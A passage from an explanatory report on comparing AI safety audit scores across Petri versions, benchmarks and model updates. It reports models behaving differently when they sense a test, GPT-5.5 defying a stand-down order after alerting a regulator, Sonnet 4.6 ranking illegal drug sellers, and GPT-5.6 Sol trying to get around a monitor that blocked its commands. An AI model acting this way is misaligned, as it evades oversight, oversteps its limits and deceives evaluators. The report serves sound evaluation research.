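Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised the existing scenarios, added 70 new ones, and introduced a realism classifier, a model that checks each message from the investigator and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Anthropic also replaced the investigators with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the judges with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

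In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see its results as neutral. Petri 3.0 lets users modify the investigator and the target separately. It also connects to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth, and has an add-on called Dish that runs the target in a real scaffold such as Claude Code.

| Version | Scenarios | Investigators | Judges | Scores per target |
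|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 111 | 5 | 5 | 2,775 |
| 2.0, January 2026 | 181 | 2 | 3 | 1,086 |
| 3.0, May 2026 | over 170 | user's choice | user's choice | – |

The January run had fewer scores per target but may well have been more precise. Its 1,086 scores come from 362 conversations (181 scenarios with two investigators), each scored by three judges. Three scores for one conversation are far from independent, and two conversations from one scenario are also related. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 between scenarios, 0.10 between conversations from the same scenario, and 0.08 between judges of the same conversation. The standard error of a model's average is then

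√(0.15²/181 + 0.10²/362 + 0.08²/1,086) = 0.013

The same calculation gives 0.015 for the October run, which had fewer scenarios. Treating the January scores as 1,086 independent observations would give 0.006, less than half the correct January figure.

At least two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, appear in both the October and the January results. In October, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for deceiving users, with Grok 4 close behind. In January, Anthropic singled out Grok 4 for its elevated rate of deception. If the two models did switch order, no rule for converting October scores to January scores could reproduce the switch. However, the October gap was small, and the scenarios, investigators and judges had all changed by January.

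Claude Opus 4.5 was also tested both times, but its scores are harder to compare. For the November 2025 system card, Anthropic used an unfinished version of Petri and tested a snapshot from before the final model. It expected the final model to show slightly more evaluation awareness and slightly better behaviour on some measures. A difference between the November and January scores could therefore come from changes in the audit or in the model.

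Anthropic avoided this problem in the system card for Opus 4.6. It used Petri 2.0 with the same investigators and judges as in January, and ran 362 conversations for each model, including Opus 4.5. Readers can compare Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without linking old and new scores.

Scores from the same version of Petri may not be comparable, because the version number doesn't specify the investigator or judge. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Petri 2.0 scenarios. Its score for concerning behaviour was 0.10 with Opus 4.7 as investigator and Opus 5 as judge, and 0.23 with Sonnet 4.6 as investigator and both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges. The second score comes from a random third of the scenarios, but that is unlikely to explain why it is more than twice as high.

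Default settings also affect the test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for version 3, explains that prefill is now off by default because many newer models no longer accept it. The realism classifier is also off, so a user who runs version 3 with the default settings doesn't get the combination that Anthropic tested in January. Smaller updates can change the test too. According to Meridian Labs, release 3.0.4 stopped investigators from changing the target's system prompt mid-conversation, and release 3.0.5 simplified tool definitions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok had rejected. An auditor who hopes to link scores later should record the exact release.

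Meridian Labs keeps the version 2 code on a separate branch, so anyone can still run the old software on a new model. A full default audit in version 3 typically takes a few hours, compared with METR's one to two weeks per model. But reproducing the January protocol also requires the four models that did the investigating and judging. If a developer retires one of them, no one can reproduce that protocol, even though the code and scenarios remain public.

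### Testing each change separately

Anthropic tested whether the rewritten scenarios and the classifier made it harder for models to recognise the audit as a test. It ran the ten models on four versions of Petri: the old and new scenarios, each with and without the classifier. Each version used two investigators and three judges. METR used the same design on a few models to separate the effects of its new tasks from those of its new scaffold.

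Anthropic mostly changed details of the scenarios. It added specific names and places, removed statements that nobody was supervising the model, and moved opportunities for misconduct to later, less obvious points in the conversation. It rebuilt a few scenarios from scratch. Some suspicious features had to stay; for example, a scenario about abuse of authority has to give the model authority. The classifier was therefore meant to remove only the avoidable signs of a test, such as users who behave implausibly or tools that return inconsistent results.

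These are the median changes in evaluation awareness for Claude models, relative to the old scenarios without the classifier:

| | Old scenarios | Rewritten scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Without classifier | – | −21.7% |
| With classifier | −37.2% | −47.3% |

If the two changes worked independently, the rewriting would leave 78.3% of the awareness and the classifier would leave 62.8% of that, a total reduction of 50.8%. The actual reduction of 47.3% is close, so the two changes overlap only slightly. The comparison is approximate because medians don't multiply exactly, and each median can cover only a few Claude models.

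The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If a model's awareness score falls from 0.20 to 0.105 on Petri's 0-to-1 scale, the fall is 47%. On the judges' original scale, the same scores are 2.8 and 1.95, a fall of 30%. An analyst applying one of these percentages to another model has to use the scale the percentage was calculated on.

The experiment doesn't provide a full conversion from October's published scores to January's. Both the old and the rewritten scenarios ran with the January investigators and judges, none of which had filled those roles in October. The experiment also left out the 70 new scenarios that the main January run included. A full conversion would need a further step for each of these differences.

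### How evaluation awareness distorts a link

Suppose a model's misbehaviour score is m when it takes the situation as real and m − d when it thinks it is in a test. If it thinks so in a share a of conversations, its average score is m − ad. When a revision lowers that share from a₁ to a₂, the average rises by

d(a₁ − a₂)

The rise depends on how often the model recognised the old audit, which varies a lot between models. With d at 0.3, a model whose awareness falls from 20% of conversations to 10.5% scores about 0.028 worse on the new version. A model that starts at 2% with the same relative fall scores only 0.003 worse. Applying the first model's adjustment to the second model's old score would add about ten times too much.

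Anthropic has some evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Its system card for Opus 4.5 describes an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Yet in the Petri ablation, most models misbehaved at broadly similar rates in all four versions. Perhaps the remaining awareness still restrained the models, or awareness fell too little to matter. Two effects may also have cancelled out, with lower awareness increasing misconduct and less obvious opportunities reducing it.

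Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, also made an audit more realistic without much change in behaviour. They gave Petri's investigator real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. The realism win rate, which is how often an audit transcript was judged more realistic than a transcript of genuine use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. For that one behaviour, old and new scores may need little adjustment.

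Correcting scores for awareness is difficult because the usual measure counts only what a model writes. Anthropic looked for models saying they were being tested when it rewrote the scenarios, and it has no firm evidence of how the rewrite affected awareness that models don't mention. Mentioned and unmentioned awareness can move in opposite directions. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic published in the Opus 4.6 system card, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked to pick out the evaluation from a pair of conversations, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. An adjustment based on what the models wrote would therefore treat Opus 4.6 as less aware, even though it was better at recognising tests.

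### A rule from one family may not suit another

Anthropic found that the changes reduced evaluation awareness in most of the ten models, especially recent Claude models. Because the effect differed between families, population invariance does not hold, and a rule computed from Claude models may convert a GPT or Gemini model's score incorrectly. Suppose a Gemini model scored 0.10 for awareness on the old version. The rule from the Claude models multiplies this by 0.527 and gives 0.053. If awareness in Gemini models fell by only 20%, the correct score would be 0.08.

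The usual check is to compute the rule from all the common models and again from each subgroup, and then see how far the converted scores disagree. If e(x) is the score that the overall rule gives to an old score x, e_j(x) is the score from subgroup j's own rule, and w_j is that subgroup's share of the models, a common summary is

D(x) = √(Σ w_j[e_j(x) − e(x)]²)

If two subgroups have equal weight and the overall rule is halfway between their rules, D is half the gap between those two rules. D should be small compared with the differences between models that the auditor wants to detect.

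Anthropic gives medians only for the Claude models, so the January figures can't complete this check. The study by Ahlqvist and colleagues allows a rougher check. They made Petri 2.0's scenarios more realistic with a method called critique refinement. The investigator drafts each message, and a copy of the target model explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The investigator then revises it, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic version. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two such rounds before a knockout contest between them. Earlier experiments used eleven rounds on a single draft.

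These are the scores for concerning behaviour before and after:

| Target | Investigator | Standard audit | More realistic audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.25 | about 0.20 |

The last figure is approximate because it combines a baseline from about 50 scenarios with an average fall of 0.43 points out of 10 on the larger set of 149.

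In the last two rows, Sonnet 4.6 got worse by 0.12 and GPT-5.5 improved by about 0.05. Adding 0.12 to every old score would therefore convert GPT-5.5's 0.25 to 0.37, nearly twice what the researchers measured. With one model standing in for each family, D is about 0.08, four times the two models' 0.02 gap on the standard audit. GPT-5.5 looked slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 before the change and much better after it.

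The Claude models differed among themselves, so one model can't represent the whole family. A line through Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in the first two rows predicts a new score of about 0.24 for Opus 4.7, but its measured score was 0.16. A rule based on the two older models would therefore have made Opus 4.7, the newest and most capable of the three, look worse than it was. The tests also differed slightly, because the researchers could give Haiku 4.5, which still accepts partial-turn prefill, eight scenarios that the other two couldn't take.

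GPT-5.5 and the Claude models reacted differently because they had misbehaved in different ways. Much of GPT-5.5's score on the standard audit came from drastic actions nobody had asked for. In one scenario it monitored emissions at a power station, found that managers were reporting false readings, and alerted the regulator. It later defied an order to stand down and sent a second alert. In the more realistic version, the plant had not exceeded its permit and the manager was reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left the remaining decisions to management.

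Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to harmful requests that looked routine. When a system prompt openly described an illegal drug marketplace, Sonnet refused to help a customer. When the prompt resembled ordinary shopping software and the customer asked for sellers with good reviews, Sonnet produced a ranked list and objected only in the next turn. GPT-5.5 refused both times. The single score for concerning behaviour adds these weaknesses together, so a revision that removes one weakness and exposes the other moves the two models' scores in opposite directions. Linking the scores for each type of behaviour separately might work better than linking the total.

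Each target helped to write its own test by advising as a critic, which complicates the comparison. The researchers rated the audits on eight characteristics and found similar shifts for all the targets they compared, towards longer conversations with less pressure and less obvious harm. But GPT-5.5's audits moved further from the original scenarios, and their score for following them fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This happened because GPT-5.5's advice kept to the scenario's purpose in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell by about as much in the 92 scenarios where the audits stayed close to the original, so the departures don't explain the difference between the model families. Still, an auditor who plans to link scores should use the same critic for every target.

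Dish's results are similarly hard to interpret. In tests on 24 coding scenarios, half of them rephrasings of the other half, Dish raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for concerning behaviour from 0.31 to 0.41 and slightly lowered GPT-5.5's. But each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, so Dish's different effects on the two scores could come from the models or from the scaffolds. Finding out which would require running a model in another company's scaffold.

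### Opportunities that models overlooked

In the January ablation, several models' scores for unprompted initiative fell, especially when Anthropic used the rewritten scenarios and the classifier together. This dimension covers surprising, high-impact actions that neither the user nor the system prompt called for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the scores probably fell because the opportunities to act now came later and among ordinary material, and some models missed or ignored them.

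As in Anthropic's coding test with hidden solutions, the score combines how often a model notices an opportunity with how often it acts on the ones it notices. Suppose two models each act on 30% of the opportunities they notice. If the first notices 90% of opportunities on the old version and 50% on the new one, its rate of unprompted action falls from 27% to 15%. If the second notices 90% on both versions, its rate stays at 27%.

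The old version therefore came closer to measuring willingness alone, while the new one measures both willingness and attention. This may help predict real behaviour, since opportunities in real work are also buried in other material. But it breaks the first requirement for equating, that both tests measure the same thing. If weaker legacy models overlook more opportunities, their scores will also fall more, and a conversion rule based on them will convert other models' old scores to values that are too low.

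An auditor can check how much this matters by correlating the common models' old and new scores. If the same models take the most initiative on both versions, the change of trait makes little practical difference. With only ten models, the estimate is rough. A correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98, and the low end is well below 0.866, the level at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other.

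Reading transcripts helps more. Ahlqvist and colleagues examined the scenarios in which GPT-5.5's score had fallen furthest and found that most now offered it a legitimate way to raise its concerns. In a few, the conversation reached its 30-turn limit before the test began. In a few others, GPT-5.5 had a comparable opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. Only this last group is good evidence of restraint. A judge model could sort every transcript this way, and the auditor could then link the scores from conversations in which the target clearly noticed such an opportunity.

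### Using older models to choose the scenarios

Older models can also influence a new audit before anyone runs it. Anthropic advises scenario writers to try their drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These misbehave more readily, so they help show whether a draft can elicit misbehavior at all. This is a sensible way to find problems, since a scenario that can't elicit misbehavior reveals little. But keeping a draft because Claude 3.7 Sonnet misbehaved in it biases the audit against that model, just as taking scenarios from its real incidents would.

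Suppose a writer has 300 draft scenarios. An old model and a new one are both susceptible to 100 of them, only the old model is susceptible to another 100, and only the new model to the last 100. Each model misbehaves in half of its runs on the drafts it is susceptible to and never on the others, so it would misbehave in 33% of runs over all 300. The writer tries each draft once on the old model and keeps those in which it misbehaves. This leaves about 50 drafts that both models are susceptible to and 50 that only the old one is. In fresh runs on these 100 scenarios, the old model misbehaves 50% of the time and the new one 25%. The two models were equally bad over the full set, but their scores now differ because the writer dropped every draft that only the new model was susceptible to.

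The bias in this example would disappear if the writer tried the drafts on both models and kept any in which either one misbehaved. Each model would then misbehave in about 36% of fresh runs. The trial runs can't be counted, because the writer chose the scenarios based on misbehaviour in them.

Petri's first release shows that models have their own triggers. Anthropic read transcripts in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported its employer's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, and identified four features of the scenarios that might have prompted it. One was dramatic remarks, such as a warning that the American drug regulator must not find out. Anthropic removed each feature in turn and retested several models. The dramatic remarks had a measurable effect only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other three features affected models more broadly. Someone who wrote an audit based on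 Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone might have filled it with dramatic remarks that hardly affect most other models.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 70 new scenarios, if any, it chose this way. If a writer does choose scenarios this way, the screening model is a poor choice of common model. Its new score is too high relative to its old one, which will distort the conversion for every other model. The auditor can leave that model out when computing the conversion rule, or recompute the rule without the scenarios it helped to choose. Both options require a record of which models were tested on which drafts.

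## A study of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks

The ten models that Anthropic ran on both versions of Petri's scenarios are too few to show reliably whether two tests measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues ran up to 192 models on eight public safety benchmarks containing 5,255 questions and requests, which they call items. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.4 Nano.

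The study ran the same models on all eight benchmarks, which makes it a very large single-group design. Any two benchmarks can therefore stand in for an old and a new audit, although none is a revision of another. Complete responses on all eight exist for 169 models. The comparisons between benchmarks use 134 of these, because the judges failed to score at least one item for each of the others. With 134 models instead of the 14 that METR reran, the standard error of an average is about a third as large, other things being equal.

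Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models, and many of these are close relatives that probably answer alike, so the sample is less varied than 192 unrelated models would be. Only three Claude models have complete responses, too few to check population invariance for that family. The tests are also much simpler than a behavioural audit. Each item is one prompt, the model gives one reply of at most 1,024 tokens, and a judge marks it pass or fail. An auditor can learn little about sabotage during a long task from finding that two benchmarks give similar results on refusals.

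### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability from the items it passes and fails, taking into account how hard each item is. The researchers used the two-parameter version:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards, θ is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply P rises with ability. "Ability" is the standard term, though on a refusal benchmark it means a tendency to refuse.

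If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0.5 passes it half the time, a model at 1.5 passes 88% of the time, and a model at −0.5 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the last two figures would be 62% and 38%, and the item would be much less useful for telling the models apart.

METR's formula for time horizons describes the same curve, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from the models' answers, and it fits a separate steepness for each item rather than for each model.

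The method can compare models that answered different items. Suppose all items have a discrimination of 1. One model answers only easy items, with a difficulty of −1, and passes 73%. Another answers only hard items, with a difficulty of 1, and passes 50%. The formula gives the first model an ability of 0 and the second an ability of 1, so the second is better despite its lower pass rate. The second model would have passed about 88% of the easy items.

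The analyst still needs common models to find out which items are hard, but not every model needs a score on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of curve to put 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks on one scale, with only about a fifth of the possible scores. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to connect one benchmark to another.

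Ho and colleagues also found that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. An auditor who calibrates a new test with legacy models can have a similar problem. If nearly all of those models fail an item, the auditor can't tell exactly how hard it is.

The zero and the unit of an ability scale are arbitrary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set them by assuming that abilities on each benchmark follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so zero is roughly the average ability of the models in the calibration. If an auditor calibrates an old and a new audit on different groups of models, the two zeros refer to different averages, and the auditor has to link the scales with common models or common items, as with ordinary scores.

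This method suits audits with an investigator model less well. The formula assumes that every model faces the same items, but an investigator adapts the conversation to each target.

### Why small groups give unstable estimates

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a few dozen items. This study had fewer than 200 models and about 5,000 items, each of which needs its own estimates of difficulty and discrimination. If ten models answer an item and only the five with the highest abilities pass, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With a few more models, at least one would probably break the pattern.

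The researchers measured this instability by splitting the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, because many had scored high in the first half by chance.

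Adding priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before seeing the data, pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values and raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Even then, with up to 96 models in each half, the best items lost a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination. A developer with four legacy models could not estimate such parameters for its own scenarios. It could instead assume that all items discriminate equally and estimate only their difficulties. The study's data contradict that assumption, but with so few models the simpler formula may still give more reliable results.

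With good item estimates, auditors can rerun a model on fewer items. An item provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. This is greatest when the model passes half the time. For an item with a discrimination of 2, it falls from 1.00 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.19 at 95%. The researchers used this to build three tests of 25 items each. On models that weren't used to choose the items, the rankings from these tests correlated with the full rankings at between 0.83 and 0.94, compared with between 0.67 and 0.90 for random sets of the same size. If a model is about to become unavailable, an auditor could therefore get a fair idea of its rank from 75 well-chosen items, as long as results from earlier models were available to choose them.

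### Whether two tests measure the same trait

The linear rule can convert scores between any two tests, even unrelated ones. It converts a score one standard deviation above average on AHB, which disguises harmful requests in literary and other humanities styles, to a score one standard deviation above average on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But models' abilities on the two tests have a correlation of −0.56, so models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

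The study's correlations show which conversions would make sense. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89, slightly above the 0.866 that Brennan suggested for the SAT. If the 134 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.92, far narrower than with Petri's ten models. The real interval is wider because some of the models are related.

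The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Method of scoring | Factor |
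|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text similarity | truthfulness |
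| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | phrase matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | safe handling of health requests | phrase matching | contextual harm |

A benchmark's stated purpose poorly predicts which factor it falls on. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, but they fall on three different factors. An auditor might well replace AdvBench (2023) with HarmBench (2024) and treat the scores as one series. But the two fall on different factors with a correlation of 0.65, so knowing a model's position on one reduces the uncertainty about its position on the other by only about a quarter.

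The scoring method may explain part of this. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks scored by phrase matching, in which a program searches the reply for set phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words could fail both. If so, the third factor partly reflects the judges, and an auditor who replaced only the judge could change which trait the test measures. Scoring the stored AdvBench replies with HarmBench's judge would test this without running any model again.

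The number of factors is also uncertain. The researchers consider only the existence of at least two traits firmly established, and some of their statistical criteria favour two. They say the factors' names summarise which benchmarks group together and still need validation. For an auditor, the correlation between the particular old and new tests matters more than the number or names of the factors.

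That correlation can be surprisingly low even when the new test contains the whole of the old one. OR-Bench-Hard correlates at about −0.7 with HarmBench, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose an old audit consists of HarmBench, and the new one averages HarmBench with OR-Bench-Hard, giving them equal weight and equal spread. With r as the correlation between the two halves, the old and new scores correlate at

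√[(1 + r)/2] = √[(1 − 0.7)/2] = 0.39

Knowing a model's old score would then reduce the uncertainty about its new score by only 8%. The auditor should report the two halves separately and continue the old series with the HarmBench half.

A high correlation in a large, mixed group may not hold among similar models. The 134 models include very permissive and very strict ones, whereas successive models from one developer may differ much less. If their old scores were half as spread out as the whole group's, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would fall from 0.89 to about 0.70. The developer should check the correlation among models like the ones it wants to compare, even though it will have fewer of them.

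### How a model can change while its name stays the same

All these methods assume that the same model took the old test and the new one. Most auditors reach models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on somebody else's computers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that companies often offer versions labeled with a date that are supposed to stay fixed, but users have no practical way to check that they do. A company may change the software and chips that run the model, or alter the model itself to block a new way of getting around its safeguards.

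A model's weights can change through further training, compression, or replacement with a smaller model trained to imitate the original. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists these changes along with changes to the system prompt. Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its calculations.

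The program used to run a model can change its scores even when the weights are identical. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on the same hardware with the same settings, changing only this program. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. It solved between 73.5% and 78.3% with the other four programs, so most of the gap was due to Ollama. The same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, more than many of the differences that safety audits are meant to detect.

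Requests for an open-weight model can also go to different hosts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies. Clark (2025) acknowledges in *Provider Variance*, OpenRouter's own account of the problem, that hosts running the same weights differ in practice.

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured the variation by having eight models label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so choosing one host would not have removed it. The results were perfectly reproducible when the researchers ran the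 models on their own hardware.

One rerun shows how much a model's host can affect a safety finding. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that the reasoning of some models, including DeepSeek's R1, often contained nonsensical phrases. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with the original code but a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original, 29.4% of the examples scored above 7, while in the rerun none scored above 5. Both hosts apparently used the same degree of compression, so an auditor who had recorded only the compression level would have missed the cause.

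### OpenAI's comparisons with its live models

Developers can change their own models too. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. A test of "GPT-4o" from that period could have been run on any of several versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* says that the performance of the model in use may differ slightly from the published figures because of system updates, final parameters or the system prompt. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that comparison values for "live models" such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values published at launch. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats this warning for previously launched models.

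Testing the latest version of an older model makes sense if the reader wants to know how a new model compares with the one it replaces. But it makes old and new scores harder to link, because the launch score and the later score may belong to different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how much the choice of version can matter by comparing GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of its predecessor, from 15 August and 3 October. The new model did better than the August version in every category of disallowed content, but slightly worse than the October version in four, including mental health and violent content. Without the dates, a reader couldn't tell whether GPT-5.1 Instant was an improvement in those four categories.

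The tests change as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against directly comparing its results with most scores in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets evolve. An appendix added less than three weeks after publication gives new results on slightly updated alignment tests. In one test, where a second model blocks a coding agent's command, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs on the first version and 7.3% on the updated one. In another, it attacked decoy targets in 55.4% of cases on the first version and 59.6% on the updated one.

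These increases could come from the updated tests, a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol, or chance. Results from GPT-6 Astra don't distinguish between these explanations, because that model made no such attempts on either version of either test.

Updates to legacy models can bias a conversion rule. The five invented models from the earlier example averaged 2.0 on an old audit and 3.0 on a new one. If their developers had improved each model by 0.2 points between the two tests, the new average would have been 2.8. The rule would then convert a retired model's old score of 2.0 to 2.8 instead of 3.0, making that model look better than it was. Testing more models on both audits wouldn't remove the error if developers were improving all of them.

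### Checking a model against its earlier answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways to detect such changes. One is to re-estimate the model's ability from 40 items and compare the result with the earlier estimate. A difference counts as a change if it exceeds the smallest gap that a 40-item test can resolve at that ability level. They calculated that this method would distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of their 134 models on at least one benchmark.

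They also tried the check on models given a system prompt that warned of an evaluation and told them to be as cautious as possible. When they used the prompt on every item, the models' abilities rose by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the pass rate on an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The check caught 84% of these runs.

When the extra caution applied only to one category of harm or after a trigger phrase, abilities rose by only about 0.3. A statistic called person-fit, which detects unlikely combinations of answers such as failures on easy items alongside passes on hard ones, worked better. It caught between 80% and 100% of these runs, depending on the prompt's wording. The researchers set its threshold so that it would also flag 10% of unaltered models. Person-fit needs no earlier results from the suspect model, so it is useful when an auditor has kept only the published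 scores.

A more demanding check, the response fingerprint, compares the model's results item by item with its stored ones. The 41 pairs of models that the ability test couldn't separate still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. To validate the method, the researchers collected fresh responses to 500 preselected items from each of 16 endpoints (models as offered at particular addresses) and matched each endpoint to the stored model that agreed with it most. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 66% to almost 100%. The method also did not separate two catalogue entries that agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with itself on a second run, presumably because both offered the same weights.

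An auditor has to know how often an unchanged model's results change when it is rerun on the same items. The median was 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, with its classifier as judge, and 25% on TruthfulQA, which scores replies by similarity, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. In a set of 500 items, those rates amount to 14 and 125 changed results. A fingerprint should therefore use items with a stable judge.

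The normal rate of disagreement also differs between endpoints. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The expected rate for this endpoint was only 2.0%, so its behaviour had almost certainly changed, although the difference could look like noise when compared with the median of 25%. The data don't show whether new weights, a different host or something else caused the change.

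A fingerprint can miss a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for this case, which looks for a few replies that are very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. Legitimate differences in settings tend instead to make all of a model's replies slightly more or less typical. Where an API returns the model's probabilities for possible next words, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect much smaller changes, down to a single step of further training. Such a small change may not affect an audit score, so a positive result is a reason to repeat some of the old scenarios before discarding the model.

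Matching fingerprints show that a model still behaves the same way on those items, but they don't prove that the weights are the same. A model that gives the same refusals might still act differently with tools. Conversations with an investigator model make poor fingerprints because they diverge after a few turns. An auditor could instead send each model a few hundred fixed prompts during the original audit, store the replies, and send the same prompts again before any rerun.

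### Running both tests on the current version

A legacy model that has changed can still serve as a common model if the auditor can rerun the old protocol. Both scores then describe the current version, and they form a valid pair as long as nothing changes between the runs. The auditor should leave the published old score out of this pair because it belongs to an earlier version, but it is still the right score for describing how the model behaved at launch.

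Open-weight models give an auditor the most control, but the auditor has to keep the program that runs the weights, its settings and the numerical precision, as well as the weights themselves. Pape and colleagues show that the same weights can score differently when run with a different setup. Higton and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the raw responses along with the fullest available record of how they ran the model. A later audit could also use those responses as the fingerprint.

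## Outside researchers' test of several Claude generations against Anthropic's constitution

Outside researchers can test several generations of a developer's models without its help while the developer still offers them. In early 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, did this with five Claude models. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan supervised the work, which appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety.

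The researchers measured how often each model broke Claude's constitution, a document of about 30,000 words describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. The study must have come out between 17 February, the date of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card, and 13 March, when Semafor covered it in *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026).

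### Turning the constitution into 205 tests

With help from Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers broke the constitution into 205 testable requirements in 19 sections, including honesty, harm avoidance and conflicts with the companies that deploy Claude. They then used Petri, with Opus 4.5 as both investigator and judge. The investigator tried to make the target model break each requirement in a conversation of up to 30 turns.

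The judge scored every transcript on 38 dimensions and flagged for review any that scored 5 or more out of 10 on at least one of several dimensions. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents then read each flagged transcript alongside the constitution and labeled it a violation, a false positive or borderline. A second round of agents decided the borderline cases. The researchers also checked some transcripts themselves, including some that the judge hadn't flagged.

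For comparison, the researchers also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which their developers had not designed to follow Anthropic's constitution. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, with each conversation treated as independent.

| Model | Conversations | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
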